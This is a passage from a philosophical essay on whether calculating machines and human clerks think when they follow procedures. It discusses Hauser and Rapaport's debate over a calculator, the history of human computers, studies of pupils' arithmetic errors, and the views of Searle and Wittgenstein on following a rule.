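The Sparky example also applies to a clerk who is adding honestly but could refuse to falsify a total. While Sparky imitates Cal, its other programs are idle and do not affect the sum. The clerk's ability to refuse is also idle during the addition. If idle abilities do not make Sparky's steps count as calculating, it is hard to see why they should make the clerk's steps count as thinking.

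The objector does better to cite abilities that people use during the calculation. Someone who divides 952 by 28 and gets 340 will probably notice that the answer is far too big, because 340 times 28 is nearly ten thousand. Their sense of the size of numbers, which is not part of the procedure, has affected the result. But a person who checks the answer this way is doing more than the calculator does, so the example counts against claim 2 and does not affect claim 3.

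Requiring many abilities also excludes more than calculators. Harnad had proposed that a machine should count as having a mind only if it could do everything people can do, including seeing, moving about and conversing. Hauser replied that no animal could pass this test, and that it threatens to exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. No single person can do most of the things that people can do. In everyday life we rely on much narrower evidence, and say that a dog wants to go out without asking whether it can hold a conversation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes machines with a few isolated skills as having genuine intelligence, "albeit piecemeal and low-level".

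Rapaport thought that Hauser had undercut his own argument by conceding that a requirement of unity may exclude Cal. Bringing in a laptop, Sparky, did not help, because the argument was about Cal. Rapaport agreed that Sparky calculates if Cal does, but he denied that its other programs make it a thinker. He argued that word processing is not a mental ability and that an ordinary computer's programs have nothing to do with one another. He then imagined "Lotus 1-2-3-∞", a program jokingly named after a popular spreadsheet, in which a calculator, a word processor, a database and endless other programs run together and share all their data. He allowed that a computer running it could perhaps be said to think.

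### Minimal and maximal thinking

Rapaport first thought Hauser's essay was obviously wrong, but his colleagues persuaded him that it was right. He explained both reactions by separating the meanings of the essay's two main words.

"Calculating" can mean carrying out the procedures of arithmetic, or it can mean computing in general, which includes anything a Turing machine can do. In the wider sense, Hauser's first premise would mean that whatever computes thinks. Rapaport considered this false. Researchers who explain the mind by computation assume that all thinking is computing, which does not imply that all computing is thinking. Hauser confirmed in his reply that he meant arithmetic, and that he was claiming only that whatever calculates thinks. His cat knows where her food bowl is but cannot add, so some thinking is not calculating.

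Rapaport used "thinking" to mean exhibiting mental abilities. Minimal thinking requires at least one such ability, and maximal thinking requires all or most of them. He took maximal thinking to be roughly what a machine would need to pass Turing's test, which requires conversing in writing so well that people cannot tell the machine from a human being. Arithmetic is neither enough for maximal thinking nor necessary for it, since a machine could do sums and fail the test, and someone who cannot do sums could pass it. Calculating is therefore not thinking in the maximal sense. It is thinking in the minimal sense, which makes Hauser's argument sound, but Rapaport found this result unexciting. He compared it to the claim that a thermostat has beliefs, which he also accepted, in a very weak sense of "belief".

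Cal falls short of maximal thinking even within arithmetic. It cannot set its own problems or interpret its own answers, and one cannot reasonably say that it knows what adding is. Rapaport thought that Cal could be "promoted" to maximal thinking if it were given more abilities, and remarked that people get there the same way.

Hauser had supported his first premise with two lists of what counts as thinking. Descartes's list includes doubting, understanding, willing, imagining and perceiving, and a dictionary's includes judging, inferring and deciding. Hauser took any one item to be enough, while Rapaport thought a thinker must do everything on the list. Each reading suits a different use of the word. A man who is deciding where to live is thinking, whether or not he is also doubting something, so one item is enough for the activity. But Descartes was describing a kind of thing, a mind, and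 he meant it to be capable of everything he listed. The four claims about long division concern the activity, so Hauser's reading suits them better. In the title of his essay, though, Hauser asks about a "thinking thing", and Cal could engage in one of the listed activities without being a thinking thing in Descartes's sense.

The remaining disagreement may seem to be only about words. Turing refused to decide whether machines can think from how people commonly use "think", because that would make the answer depend on something like an opinion poll. *Philosophical Foundations* makes the same point with vehicles. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, while the Russian word for swimming does apply to ships, and these differences in usage don't matter to naval engineers.

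Hauser replied that even the minimal claim is controversial. Searle and Dretske deny that a calculator like Cal really adds or has any mental ability, and Descartes would have denied it too. If Cal has even one mental ability, all three are mistaken about what Cal does as well as about what to call it.

### How simple a thinker can be

Rapaport tested the minimal sense by imagining simpler and simpler devices. Cal Jr. can add but cannot subtract, multiply or divide. If adding is part of calculating and calculating is thinking, then Cal Jr. thinks. MiniCal can add only 2 and 3. Rapaport supposed that people's intuitions would falter here, but he thought that Hauser, to be consistent, would have to say that MiniCal thinks too. MicroCal, an idea Rapaport credited to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. NanoCal is a piece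 of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5". Rapaport then asked about a book of mathematical tables, the printed text of Cal's program and an encyclopedia.

He admitted he did not know where thinking stops. His best guess was that the boundary lies between dynamic systems, which are physical devices executing programs, and static ones, such as texts and reference books. He likened the question to whether viruses and crystals are alive.

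The parity argument gives some support to this guess, because it applies only to things that carry out procedures. The card does nothing. A person reads one side, turns it over and reads the other, and if anyone is thinking, it is that person. But the boundary is not sharp, because adding a spring that flips the card when someone presses it would make it a moving device that responds to a question with the right answer. MiniCal might contain little more than that. A person who follows the same procedure as MiniCal says "five" on hearing "two plus three", without working anything out. It is much less clear that this person is thinking than that someone doing long division is, so at this end of the series parity leaves us almost as uncertain about the person as about the device.

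Hauser objected to the idea that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a drinking glass, and we could say that the lake contains water maximally and the glass minimally, but both contain water in the same sense. Hauser thought that a person likewise differs from a cat, and a cat from Cal, only in having more mental abilities. Rapaport himself had written that there are degrees of thinking, with people at one end of a spectrum and calculators nearer the other, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the word changes its meaning. Hauser also cited Searle's principle that one should not multiply the meanings of a word beyond necessity.

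The comparison is persuasive about the word "thinks", but it does not show that Cal thinks. Someone who believes that Cal has no mental abilities will say that this glass is empty. And many words with a single sense apply only above a certain amount. A man with one coin has money in the same sense as a millionaire, but he is not rich, and we don't need two meanings of "rich" to say so. "Thinks" might work like "rich", so Cal could have one mental ability and still not be a thinker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility with the question of whether seeming intelligence must reach some threshold to be real. Hauser could fairly ask where the threshold lies and why, as he did about unity, but people use "rich" without being able to say how much money it requires or why.

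Apart from the question of senses, Hauser and Rapaport disagree very little about Cal. Both hold that it has at least one mental ability and lacks most of the ones people have.

### Both, neither, or not settled

Writers have drawn three conclusions from the parity argument, and each of them needs something that parity alone does not supply.

The affirmative conclusion, which follows from claims 1, 2 and 3, is that a person and a machine that carry out the same procedure are both thinking when they do so. Besides parity, it requires that the person is thinking in the steps that the two share. If all the thinking in long division lies in guessing how many times 28 goes into 95, and the machine subtracts instead, the verdict on the person does not carry over to the machine. The conclusion also applies to only one procedure at a time, because a person may think while dividing but not while alphabetizing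 papers. It establishes only minimal thinking. A calculator that thinks in this sense has one mental ability, and nothing follows about whether it has others.

The negative conclusion, that neither the person nor the machine is thinking in carrying out the procedure, follows from claims 2, 3 and 4. The argument for it therefore begins with the verdict that the calculator isn't thinking and extends that verdict to the person. The reason for the verdict has to concern the steps themselves, for instance that none of them takes any insight. If we say instead that the calculator isn't thinking because it lacks consciousness, we have named something that the person has, and we no longer have grounds to treat the two alike.

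The Potomac Institute's *Can Humans Think?* gives a reason of this kind, then questions whether people think at all. It argues that a pupil who has memorised that nine nines are 81 is only looking up an entry in a table, which is not thinking. A pupil who has forgotten it and works out that 9 × (10 − 1) is 90 − 9 does some thinking. A Turing machine only looks up entries in its table of instructions, so neither it nor any digital computer can think. If a digital computer could one day convince most people that it reasons as well as any human, then human thought would be no more than what such a computer does, and people could not think either.

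This argument has two gaps. First, a computer can also work out 90 − 9, by looking up entries in its table. The article therefore cannot count the pupil's working as thinking and also hold that nothing made up of look-ups is thinking, unless it shows that the pupil is doing something else. Second, a convincing performance does not establish an equivalent mind, because a machine may reach the same answers as a person by different steps, and parity applies only where the steps are the same. The Potomac Institute itself leaves open that the brain may take steps outside Turing's model.

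The negative conclusion about long division does not imply that people never think, because it concerns only what they do while they follow that procedure. A clerk who is not thinking as he adds a column may well be thinking when he decides which columns to add or wonders why the total is lower than last year's. To show that people never think, one would need two further premises: that everything we call human thinking consists in carrying out procedures, and that no procedure amounts to thinking. Turing's analysis of the clerk supports neither, because it covers only calculating by rote. Even someone who accepts the first premise can reject the second. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, all thought could be computation without all computation being thought. The computation in the clerk's brain when he wonders about the total might then be thought, even if long division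 is not.

The neutral conclusion is that carrying out a procedure does not by itself settle whether something thinks. Parity leaves open whether the person and the calculator are both thinking or neither is, and the neutral conclusion does not choose between these options. To draw it, we still need a reason to believe that the answer could go either way; otherwise we are only reporting that nobody has decided. One possible reason is that some procedures amount to thinking and others do not, so we have to look at the particular procedure. This is compatible with claim 3. Another is that the same procedure can be thinking in one case and not in another, because only one case involves consciousness or some other extra ingredient. Anyone who gives that reason has abandoned claim 3 and cannot present the neutral conclusion as a result of the parity argument.

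On either version, the fact that a machine is carrying out steps doesn't prove that it isn't thinking. This bears on the more modest form of Lovelace's objection, according to which the machine does the work but carrying out steps takes no thinking. Anyone who says this about the machine has to say it about a person who takes the same steps. Many people would accept that for a clerk adding a column of numbers, but fewer would accept it for a student who tests a logical formula by filling in its truth table, although that is just as much a procedure.

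## Whether people think while they follow a procedure

We can look at what people do when they calculate to test the conclusion that neither a person nor a machine thinks while carrying out a procedure.

A clerk who adds up a firm's wages may be doing four things. He attends to the steps, which means keeping his place in the column and not losing the carry. He may understand what the steps are about, if he knows that the figures are wages in pounds. He may have chosen the procedure, by deciding that the job called for a total and not an average. And he may notice that a result is wrong, for instance if one week's wages exceed what the firm earns in a year. Any of the last three can be missing. A clerk who adds rows of unfamiliar squiggles doesn't know what they stand for, and somebody else has decided what he should do with them. But he still has to attend to the steps, or he will soon put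 a squiggle in the wrong place.

### Habit and intelligent practice

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted habits with intelligent practices. People acting from habit repeat what they did before, while people engaged in an intelligent practice are still learning, so each performance changes later ones. Soldiers learn to slope arms and children learn multiplication tables by drill, until they can respond without paying attention. Training includes drill but also develops the learner's judgement. A man on a pavement usually walks from habit, while a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark takes care over every step and is ready for a slip.

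Ryle held that a mountaineer who thinks as he walks is doing one thing in a particular way, rather than walking and also thinking about walking. If Ryle is right, two clerks could write the same digits in the same order while only one of them was thinking. The thinking clerk would slow down at a smudged figure and recheck a total that looked odd.

The clerk has to keep looking out for smudges whether or not he finds any, and this takes effort throughout the sum. So his readiness is not idle when there are no smudges, unlike the unused programs on Hauser's laptop. Ryle's contrast does not separate people from machines, though, because engineers can build some readiness into a machine. Ordinary calculators already show an error when someone tries to divide by zero.

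On Ryle's view, then, a clerk who adds with care is thinking, and one who adds from habit is not. Adding with care means paying attention and noticing mistakes, so a clerk could do it without knowing what the figures were for. Whether people who calculate all day do it from habit is a question of fact.

### How calculation came to seem mechanical

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony started a project to calculate some 200,000 logarithms, to at least fourteen decimal places, in honour of the new metric system. The historian Lorraine Daston recounts in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2018) that Prony had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in a pin factory and decided to make logarithms the same way. He divided his staff into three tiers. A few distinguished mathematicians developed the general formulas. Seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas into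 numbers that others could work with. The remaining seventy or eighty workers knew only elementary arithmetic, and each did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day.

Addition and subtraction were enough because the mathematicians used the method of differences. In a table of squares, for example, the entries 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences grow by 2 each time. A worker who doesn't know what a square is can still find the next one by adding 2 to 7, which makes 9, and then adding 9 to 16, which makes 25. Logarithms are less regular, but several rounds of differences approximate them very closely over a short stretch of the table.

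Prony's arrangement gave the four activities to different people. The upper tiers chose the procedure, and only they needed to understand it. The workers did every sum in duplicate, so comparing the two copies would expose errors without anyone having to recognise an implausible logarithm. The workers only had to attend to the steps.

Prony was struck by how little intelligence this took. He wrote that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers "who had the most limited intelligence", whose existence was, so to speak, automatic. Charles Babbage, who often repeated the remark, judged that the work of the third tier "may almost be termed mechanical". He proposed that a machine do it, which led to his Difference Engine.

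Prony's remark is weak evidence that the workers were not thinking. He could count errors, but nobody in the 1790s had a test of intelligence, so he was relying on his impression of people far below him in rank. A worker who makes few errors may also be concentrating unusually well. The word "mechanical" was partly a judgement of rank. Daston explains in an interview with Gross, *Historicizing the Self-Evident* (2020), that long before Prony it was already a term of contempt for manual work and the people who did it. Shakespeare's "rude mechanicals", for example, are artisans. Prony's staff worked with quill pens, and Daston says that until the late nineteenth century people called calculation mechanical labour even though it involved no machines.

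Other employers organised the work less strictly. From 1767 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal at Greenwich, produced the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigators, with human computers who worked at home. Each calculated a whole month of tides or positions of the moon, following written instructions and looking up values in as many as fourteen books of tables. A second person, the "anti-computer", did the same calculations, and a "comparer" checked one set against the other. Daston describes this as step-by-step work that was "by no means mechanical".

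Edwin Dunkin, the son of one of these computers, started at the Greenwich observatory in August 1838, aged seventeen. A supervisor gave him a large book of printed forms for calculating the position of Mercury, and very little instruction. Dunkin recalled making his first entries with "a slow and tremulous hand", unsure whether they were right, until he had studied the examples in the tables. By eight in the evening, twelve hours after he started, the older computers were complimenting him. He followed a procedure all day, but in the morning he also had to work out what it was.

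Human computers complained more about the strain of concentrating than about the difficulty of the work. When their superiors tried to add an hour to the working day in 1837 to finish the calculations for Halley's Comet, some protested that regular hours were already enough for such "oppressive and tedious application of the mind". In 1838 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, cut the Greenwich computers' day from eleven hours to eight.

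Daston finds that machines moved the mental burden of calculation without removing it, although inventors had promised for centuries that machines would relieve this strain. Part of the burden moved to supervisors. At the *Nautical Almanac*, one human computer had calculated the moon's transits alone in four or five months. In the 1930s the superintendent, Leslie Comrie, divided the job between six or seven people and their machines, which required 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines and their operators now made up 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation.

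The rest of the burden moved to the operators, most of them women, whom employers could pay less. Psychologists who tested operators on the French railways in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation, from inserting the paper to clearing the numbers. They found that the movements could become automatic with practice but that attention had to be "continuous and concentrated". The railways' head of accounting, who was keen on efficiency, thought operators of punched-card machines could work at most six and a half hours a day, and only for fourteen consecutive days a month.

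This evidence counts against the idea that human computers worked from habit. A typist can keep typing while her mind wanders, but people who let their minds wander while calculating made mistakes. Around 1900, psychologists regarded the ability to attend to a dull task as the essence of a conscious act of will, and they tested it with long sums. But attention may not be enough for thinking. A sentry who watches an empty horizon all night is paying close attention, but he may not be working anything out.

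Calculation had meanwhile lost its standing as intellectual work. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries people took a child's feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of mathematical genius, but by the end of the nineteenth century such feats were music-hall acts. When the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies against four department-store cashiers in the 1890s, the best cashier beat one of the prodigies at multiplying by small numbers, though the prodigy won on longer problems. Binet credited the prodigies mainly with memory and force of attention. Machines had not yet taken over most of the work, and according to a French survey of calculating machines, mental calculation, with writing and tables, still predominated in science in 1933.

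The loss of standing is therefore weak evidence about whether people think when they calculate. Someone who subtracted logarithms in 1900 did much the same as someone who subtracted them in 1750, and only other people's opinion of the work had changed. A defender of the negative conclusion could answer that the earlier opinion was wrong, and that Prony showed how little insight the work needs. He did show that, but insight belongs to choosing and understanding a procedure, and his workers did neither.

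### Rules without reasons

Schools are a good place to study what understanding adds, because teachers often teach a procedure without explaining why it works. In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Skemp (1976) used "relational understanding" to mean knowing both what to do and why, and "instrumental understanding" to mean "rules without reasons". He had not thought of the second as understanding until he realised that many pupils and teachers called it that.

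The difference shows when a question doesn't quite fit the rule. A student teacher asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. They answered 300 square centimetres, "because area is always in square centimetres". Another pupil had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the points, multiplying, and then putting back the total number of decimal places in the two numbers. He used the same method to divide 4.8 by 0.6 and got 0.08 instead of 8. Skemp did not think him stupid, since the boy was only extending a rule that had always worked.

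These are classroom anecdotes, though most teachers could add to them. Skemp also acknowledged that rules without reasons are often quicker and more reliable, and that even mathematicians who know the reasons often use "instrumental thinking". A mathematician who divides fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying may take the same steps as the pupil and not use her understanding of why the rule works. She would need that understanding if the rule stopped fitting the problem.

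*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) is a case study of one such pupil. Benny was twelve, had an IQ of 110 to 115, and had used the Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) programme since second grade. Pupils worked through the material alone, an aide marked their answers against a key, and they needed 80 per cent to pass a test. Benny's teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics.

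Erlwanger asked Benny to explain his methods, at first without correcting him or hinting at which answers were right. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a point, so 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He multiplied 0.7 by 0.5 and correctly got 0.35, because each number had one decimal place and so the answer needed two. He used the same rule for addition, so 0.3 + 0.4 came to 0.07. He thought that fractions had "100 different kinds of rules" and that a very clever man must have taken about fifty years to invent them.

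Benny kept passing partly because some of his rules gave right answers. When he fell short of 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own answers to fit. He knew that one answer can take several forms and that the key listed only one, so when the aide marked him wrong, he assumed he had just written the wrong form. He agreed that finding answers was like a game and called it "a wild goose chase".

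Benny seems to have been thinking, even though he didn't understand what decimals stand for. He looked for patterns, chose between rules and defended his choices with arguments, some of them good. His case shows that a pupil can reach the right answers by a procedure without understanding it, and that someone who lacks understanding may still be thinking hard about something else. Because the study covers only one boy, it doesn't show how common this is.

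It also suggests how understanding helps people notice mistakes. Erlwanger visited the school twice a week for eight weeks to give Benny remedial lessons. Five weeks later Benny still said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. But he had measured himself at 157.5 cm and a friend at 145.5 cm, and he knew that their combined height was 303.0 cm, whereas his rule gave 30.30. Nothing in his written sums had made him suspicious, but this discrepancy bothered him, and he began to look for an explanation.

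Mistakes that follow rules, as Benny's did, are common. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on computer programs that had analysed thousands of pupils' subtraction work. They called a faulty version of a procedure a "bug". A pupil's bug had to account for his whole test, predicting which questions he would get wrong and every digit of his wrong answers. They distinguished bugs from slips, in which a pupil does something he didn't intend. Nearly all the faulty procedures differed only slightly from the correct one.

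Up to this point the pupils look much like machines running a faulty program. But Brown and VanLehn also wanted to know where bugs come from, and their answer was that pupils get stuck. Take 305 − 87. The pupil cannot take 7 from 5, so he needs to borrow from the next column, where he finds a 0. If he never learned how to borrow from 0, his procedure tells him to do something he thinks impossible. A typical computer program would stop, but pupils tend to invent a way round the obstacle. One might leave the 0 alone and carry on as if he had borrowed from it, which gives 228. Another might borrow from the 3 and leave the 0 as it was, which gives 128. (The correct answer is 218.)

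At that moment the pupil has run out of procedure to follow and is choosing what to do, so the negative conclusion no longer describes him. Brown and VanLehn modelled these repairs with formal rules, some to propose ways round the obstacle and others to reject unreasonable proposals. But a programmer could give a machine the same rules, so the contrast between the pupil and a machine is less sharp than it looks.

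Pupils do some of this work even before they get stuck. The evidence in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) suggests that pupils learn arithmetic mostly by inferring the procedures from worked examples, contrary to the common belief that they learn it by understanding a teacher's explanation. A pupil who seems to do only what the teacher told him may therefore have worked out much of the procedure himself, which is also how he can arrive at one the teacher never taught.

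### People who know the rule and misapply it

Adults can misapply a rule they know, even when it has only one step. A whole number is even if its last digit is even, yet Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that some educated adults classify 798 as odd. People also often deny that triangles with three unequal sides are triangles. They make these mistakes with or without time pressure, even when they can state the rule in full.

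The mistakes follow a pattern. A sizeable minority believe that 400 is more even than 798, and that an equilateral triangle is the best example of a triangle. *Even or odd* (Barncard, 2013) describes another of Lupyan's tests, in which participants imagined a contest open only to grandmothers, each with an equal chance of winning. People tended to think a woman of 68 with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a woman of 39 with a newborn grandchild. They knew that both women qualified, but were still influenced by how typical each seemed.

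One explanation for 798 is that two of its three digits are odd. Familiarity may also contribute. *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account* (2018) proposes that a number seems more even if it is easy to divide, belongs to a multiplication table or is a square. Three-quarters of the results in the tables are even, since only an odd number times an odd number gives an odd result. The proposal would help to explain 400, the square of 20. Both explanations could be true, and in either case something that isn't in the rule affects people's judgement.

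Lupyan concludes that human procedures only approximate their rules and "never fully abstract from the specifics of the input". He takes this as a reason to reconsider the idea that the mind is a digital computer. That goes further than the evidence, because a digital computer could make the same mistakes if it ran a program that judged numbers by their resemblance to typical examples. The findings do undermine the assumption that a person who knows a rule and tries to apply it will take exactly the steps it prescribes.

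The parity argument depends on that assumption because it compares a person with a machine that takes the same steps. Turing's obedient clerk is an idealisation, and a real clerk may look at the whole of 798 when the rule mentions only the 8. But people can follow rules much more closely than this. In Medical Xpress' *Understanding the difference between 'human smart' and 'computer smart'* (2013), Lupyan says that some people excel at following simple rules and that the real puzzle is how anyone manages it. Groups of clerks manage it partly by using printed forms and having people compare duplicate sums. The negative conclusion therefore applies to people whose work keeps them close to the listed steps, and much less to someone who glances at a number and calls it odd.

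A defender of the negative conclusion can fairly say that these mistakes are not evidence of thinking. Someone who calls 798 odd has not had an insight, and he fails to notice the error even though he knows the rule.

### What happened when calculators learned the purpose

The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about people who worked faster once they knew what their calculations were for. During the Second World War he took charge of a group that did long calculations on IBM punched-card machines at Los Alamos, where the United States was developing the atomic bomb. The army had recruited clever young men with some engineering ability but, for secrecy, told them nothing about the numbers they were punching. The work went slowly. Feynman got permission to explain its purpose to them in a lecture, and they then began to improve the methods and to work at night without supervision. They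 solved nine problems in the three months after the lecture, compared with three in the nine months before it.

By those figures they worked nine times as fast, but the source is an anecdote from a talk Feynman gave some thirty years later. He had no comparison group. Besides hearing the lecture, the team also found a way to run several sets of cards through the machines at once, which would have saved time whatever the men knew about the bomb. Excitement about helping to win the war may also have mattered as much as understanding the numbers.

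The men changed the procedure, so even if we take the story at face value, it doesn't show that understanding speeds up a fixed one. Once they knew what the numbers meant, they could choose better methods and, presumably, recognise a suspicious result. Of the four activities, understanding helped with choosing and noticing, as it did for Benny when he measured his height. The story doesn't tell us whether the men were thinking when they punched cards without knowing what the numbers meant.

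### Deliberate calculation as a central case of thinking

Many psychologists would say that people are thinking when they work through a procedure. Dual-process theories distinguish quick, automatic mental processes, such as recognising a face, from slow ones that take effort and depend on working memory, the small store that holds what we are using at the moment. Daniel Kahneman's standard example of the slow type, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), is the sum 17 × 24. Most people have to recall the method they learned at school and apply it, for instance by working out that 17 × 20 is 340 and remembering this while they multiply 17 by 4. Kahneman reported that people's pupils widen and their hearts beat faster during such work. He called it a prototype of slow thinking, although it consists of carrying out a procedure.

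This is close to the opposite of Babbage's view, but both views can be right about the same clerk because they describe different aspects of his work. Those who call the work mechanical mean that he didn't choose the procedure and needn't understand it, while psychologists who call it thinking mean that he attends to the steps and holds intermediate results in his head.

Psychologists disagree about whether following rules is what makes this work thinking. Steven Sloman's influential 1996 version of the theory contrasted a rule-based system with an associative one. In 2013, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich no longer treated rules as essential, and defined the slow type partly by its use of working memory. On their definition, the effort of working out 17 × 24 counts because it uses working memory. A person who writes down 340 has less to remember, and if he has a note for every step, as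 Turing imagined, he needs very little working memory.

Practice reduces the effort as well. A young child may find 6 + 9 by counting on from 9, while an adult remembers that the answer is 15. Someone who has added columns of numbers for years may do easily what a beginner must concentrate hard to do, even if both write the same digits in the same order. In the psychologists' sense, the beginner is thinking more than the expert.

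According to one principle, if two things do the same thing, either both are thinking in doing it or neither is. If "the same thing" means the same listed steps, and thinking means effortful attention, the principle can fail even between two people, because a beginner may have to concentrate on steps that an expert completes without effort. A defender of the principle could answer that the beginner and the expert take different steps inside their heads. That is probably true, but a person and a calculator also differ inside, even when their listed steps match. So the evidence that calculating takes mental effort is a good reason to say that the beginner is thinking, but no reason to say that a calculator is, since it completes the steps without having to concentrate.

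## Following a rule and merely behaving as the rule says

On the as-if view, a person who divides 952 by 28 follows the rules of long division, while a calculator only behaves as the rules say. If this view is right, the parity argument fails.

### Planets, clerks and computers

A planet moves in accordance with the law of gravitation, but it does not consult the law to find out where to go. Proudfoot and Copeland use this standard example in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind* to show that an algorithm may let us calculate what a system will do even though the system itself carries out no algorithm. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for an unknown planet pulling at it, and found Neptune, rather than concluding that Uranus had made a mistake.

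A clerk can make mistakes because he reads his instructions. If his employer crosses out "add" and writes "subtract", he subtracts the same figures instead. But he may misread the new word, and when a colleague points this out, he can see that he went wrong and redo the calculation.

A computer with a stored program resembles the clerk in that its instructions help to produce its behaviour, whereas a planet has no instructions inside it. The computer holds its instructions as rows of digits, and if a programmer changes one digit, the machine may subtract where it used to add. Electrical interference can also corrupt a digit on its way from the store, which is a kind of misreading. But an ordinary computer carries on after such an error, even if someone points at the screen and objects.

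If following a rule only requires being guided by stored instructions, a programmed computer follows rules. (A simple calculator may not, if its circuits add without stored instructions.) A critic of parity therefore has to find something else that the clerk has and the computer lacks.

### Searle on the meaning of a rule

Searle proposed that the missing element is meaning. In his 1984 BBC Reith Lectures, he held that computers do not follow rules in the sense that people do. When a person follows a rule, the rule's meaning helps cause what they do. A visitor to Britain who follows the rule "drive on the left" keeps left because he knows what those words mean. A computer's steps depend only on the form of its symbols, so in Searle's view it follows rules only in a manner of speaking.

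Searle later gave the example of his dog Ludwig, who was good at catching tennis balls. A physicist could work out a bouncing ball's path from its speed and elasticity, and some psychologists would say that the dog unconsciously does the same mathematics. Searle objected that the dog could never become aware of following those mathematical rules. *Searle's Argument*, a university course page, makes the same objection, pointing out that nobody explains hammering by supposing that nails carry out hammering algorithms.

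The dog and the nail show that a rule can describe something's behaviour without guiding it. They do not settle the case of a programmed computer, whose instructions are physically present and affect what it does. For that case Searle has to rely on his claim about meaning, and it is not obvious how the meaning of a rule moves a clerk's pencil. Searle held that mental states are features of the brain, which we can describe either in mental terms or in terms of nerve cells. The clerk's grasp of "carry the one" must then move the pencil by way of nerve cells, and no single cell understands "carry". Rapaport (1988), in *To Think or Not to Think*, a review of Searle's published lectures, asks why an explanation of how a brain can represent the world should not also apply to a computer. He thinks that mental phenomena can exist in many media, including computers.

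Searle replied that a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer. He argued for this separately, with the Chinese room thought experiment, so his point about rules depends on that argument. If the symbols could mean something to a machine, he would have no further reason to deny that the machine follows rules.

### "Humans who calculate"

Wittgenstein's remark that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate" suggests a different objection, which does not depend on what happens inside a person or a machine. The remark is so short that it can be read in opposite ways, and *Wittgenstein, Turing and Gödel*, the abstract of a talk, asks whether he meant to embrace Turing's model of calculation or reject it. He was at least right about the model's origin, since Turing arrived at his machines by analysing a man with a pencil. A Turing machine's table specifies what to write next, so anyone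 working from it can write the wrong thing, whereas a physical device built to match the table does whatever its parts make it do.

In his notes on mathematics, Wittgenstein also asked, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" He imagined a machine that had come into existence by accident. When an animal walks over its keys, it produces 500, the product of 25 and 20, but nobody has set the problem or is waiting to use the answer. Lupacchini reports that Wittgenstein thought it essential to mathematics that its signs are also used "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics, as when people count chairs. Without that use, the machine's 500 would be only a pattern that its parts had produced.

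Turing attended Wittgenstein's lectures in Cambridge in 1939, and the two men argued about whether a multiplication is like an experiment. Turing said that looking up figures in a table is similar to putting weights on a scale, because in both cases one wants to see what will happen in the end. Wittgenstein answered that people have already fixed what counts as obeying the rules of a calculation, so its result is right or wrong, whereas the outcome of an experiment is whatever happens. He later added that if people kept getting different results and could not come to an understanding about them, they would not be calculating at all.

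Stuart Shanker developed these remarks into an argument against machines. *What Does “Computing” Mean?*, an essay based on one of his papers, explains that he ties calculating to the ability to teach, justify, correct and explain what one does by referring to the rule. Giving the right answers shows only that a mechanism behaves regularly. Breaking the rule into tiny steps does not change this, because each step still has to be something that people could cite as a reason. A step that nobody could cite would be a statement of what causes what, not a rule. Shanker concludes that the machine substitutes for part of a human practice without taking part in it.

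Wittgenstein compared the sentence "A machine thinks" to asking whether the number 3 has a colour. In *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, Nyiri quotes Shanker's similar claim that the concept of consciousness "simply cannot be applied to a machine", rather than that computers happen to lack consciousness. No engineer could refute this kind of claim by building a better machine, but that also makes it hard to defend. If the claim is about how people use words, one difficulty is that people do say that calculators calculate. Another is that Wittgenstein's own test was whether something resembles a living human being and behaves like one, and some future machine might do that much better than a calculator.

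Proudfoot and Copeland accept that Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. They illustrate the distinction with a grocer from the opening of his *Philosophical Investigations*. Asked for five red apples, the grocer opens a drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart, and takes out an apple of that colour for each number up to five. Two people could make exactly the same movements even if only one of them was following the rules and understood the request. On Wittgenstein's account, as they present it, that person meets three conditions. She acts within a custom, in a society whose members follow rules. She has been trained in what she ought to do. And she judges whether her own actions and other people's are correct.

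Proudfoot and Copeland disagree with Shanker's claim that Turing took his 1936 analysis of calculation to imply that the mind is a machine. They reply that the analysis does not imply this, and that there is no reason to think Turing believed it did. His paper proves that no Turing machine can produce certain sequences of digits. It is therefore at least conceivable that a brain does something no such machine could imitate, and we can find out whether any brain does only by studying brains. What Turing proved about clerks does not settle whether Shanker is right about rules.

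Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, denies that the two men were opponents. She regards a Turing machine as what Wittgenstein called a language-game, a simplified pattern of using words and signs while doing something. In this one, a person calculates step by step from a rule without thinking about it. In her view, Wittgenstein wrote "humans who calculate" to remind readers of what Turing had done, not to object to it, because they might mistake a demand that people make of a machine for a property of the machine. For example, we say that a machine can move only in certain ways and forget that its parts could bend, break or melt.

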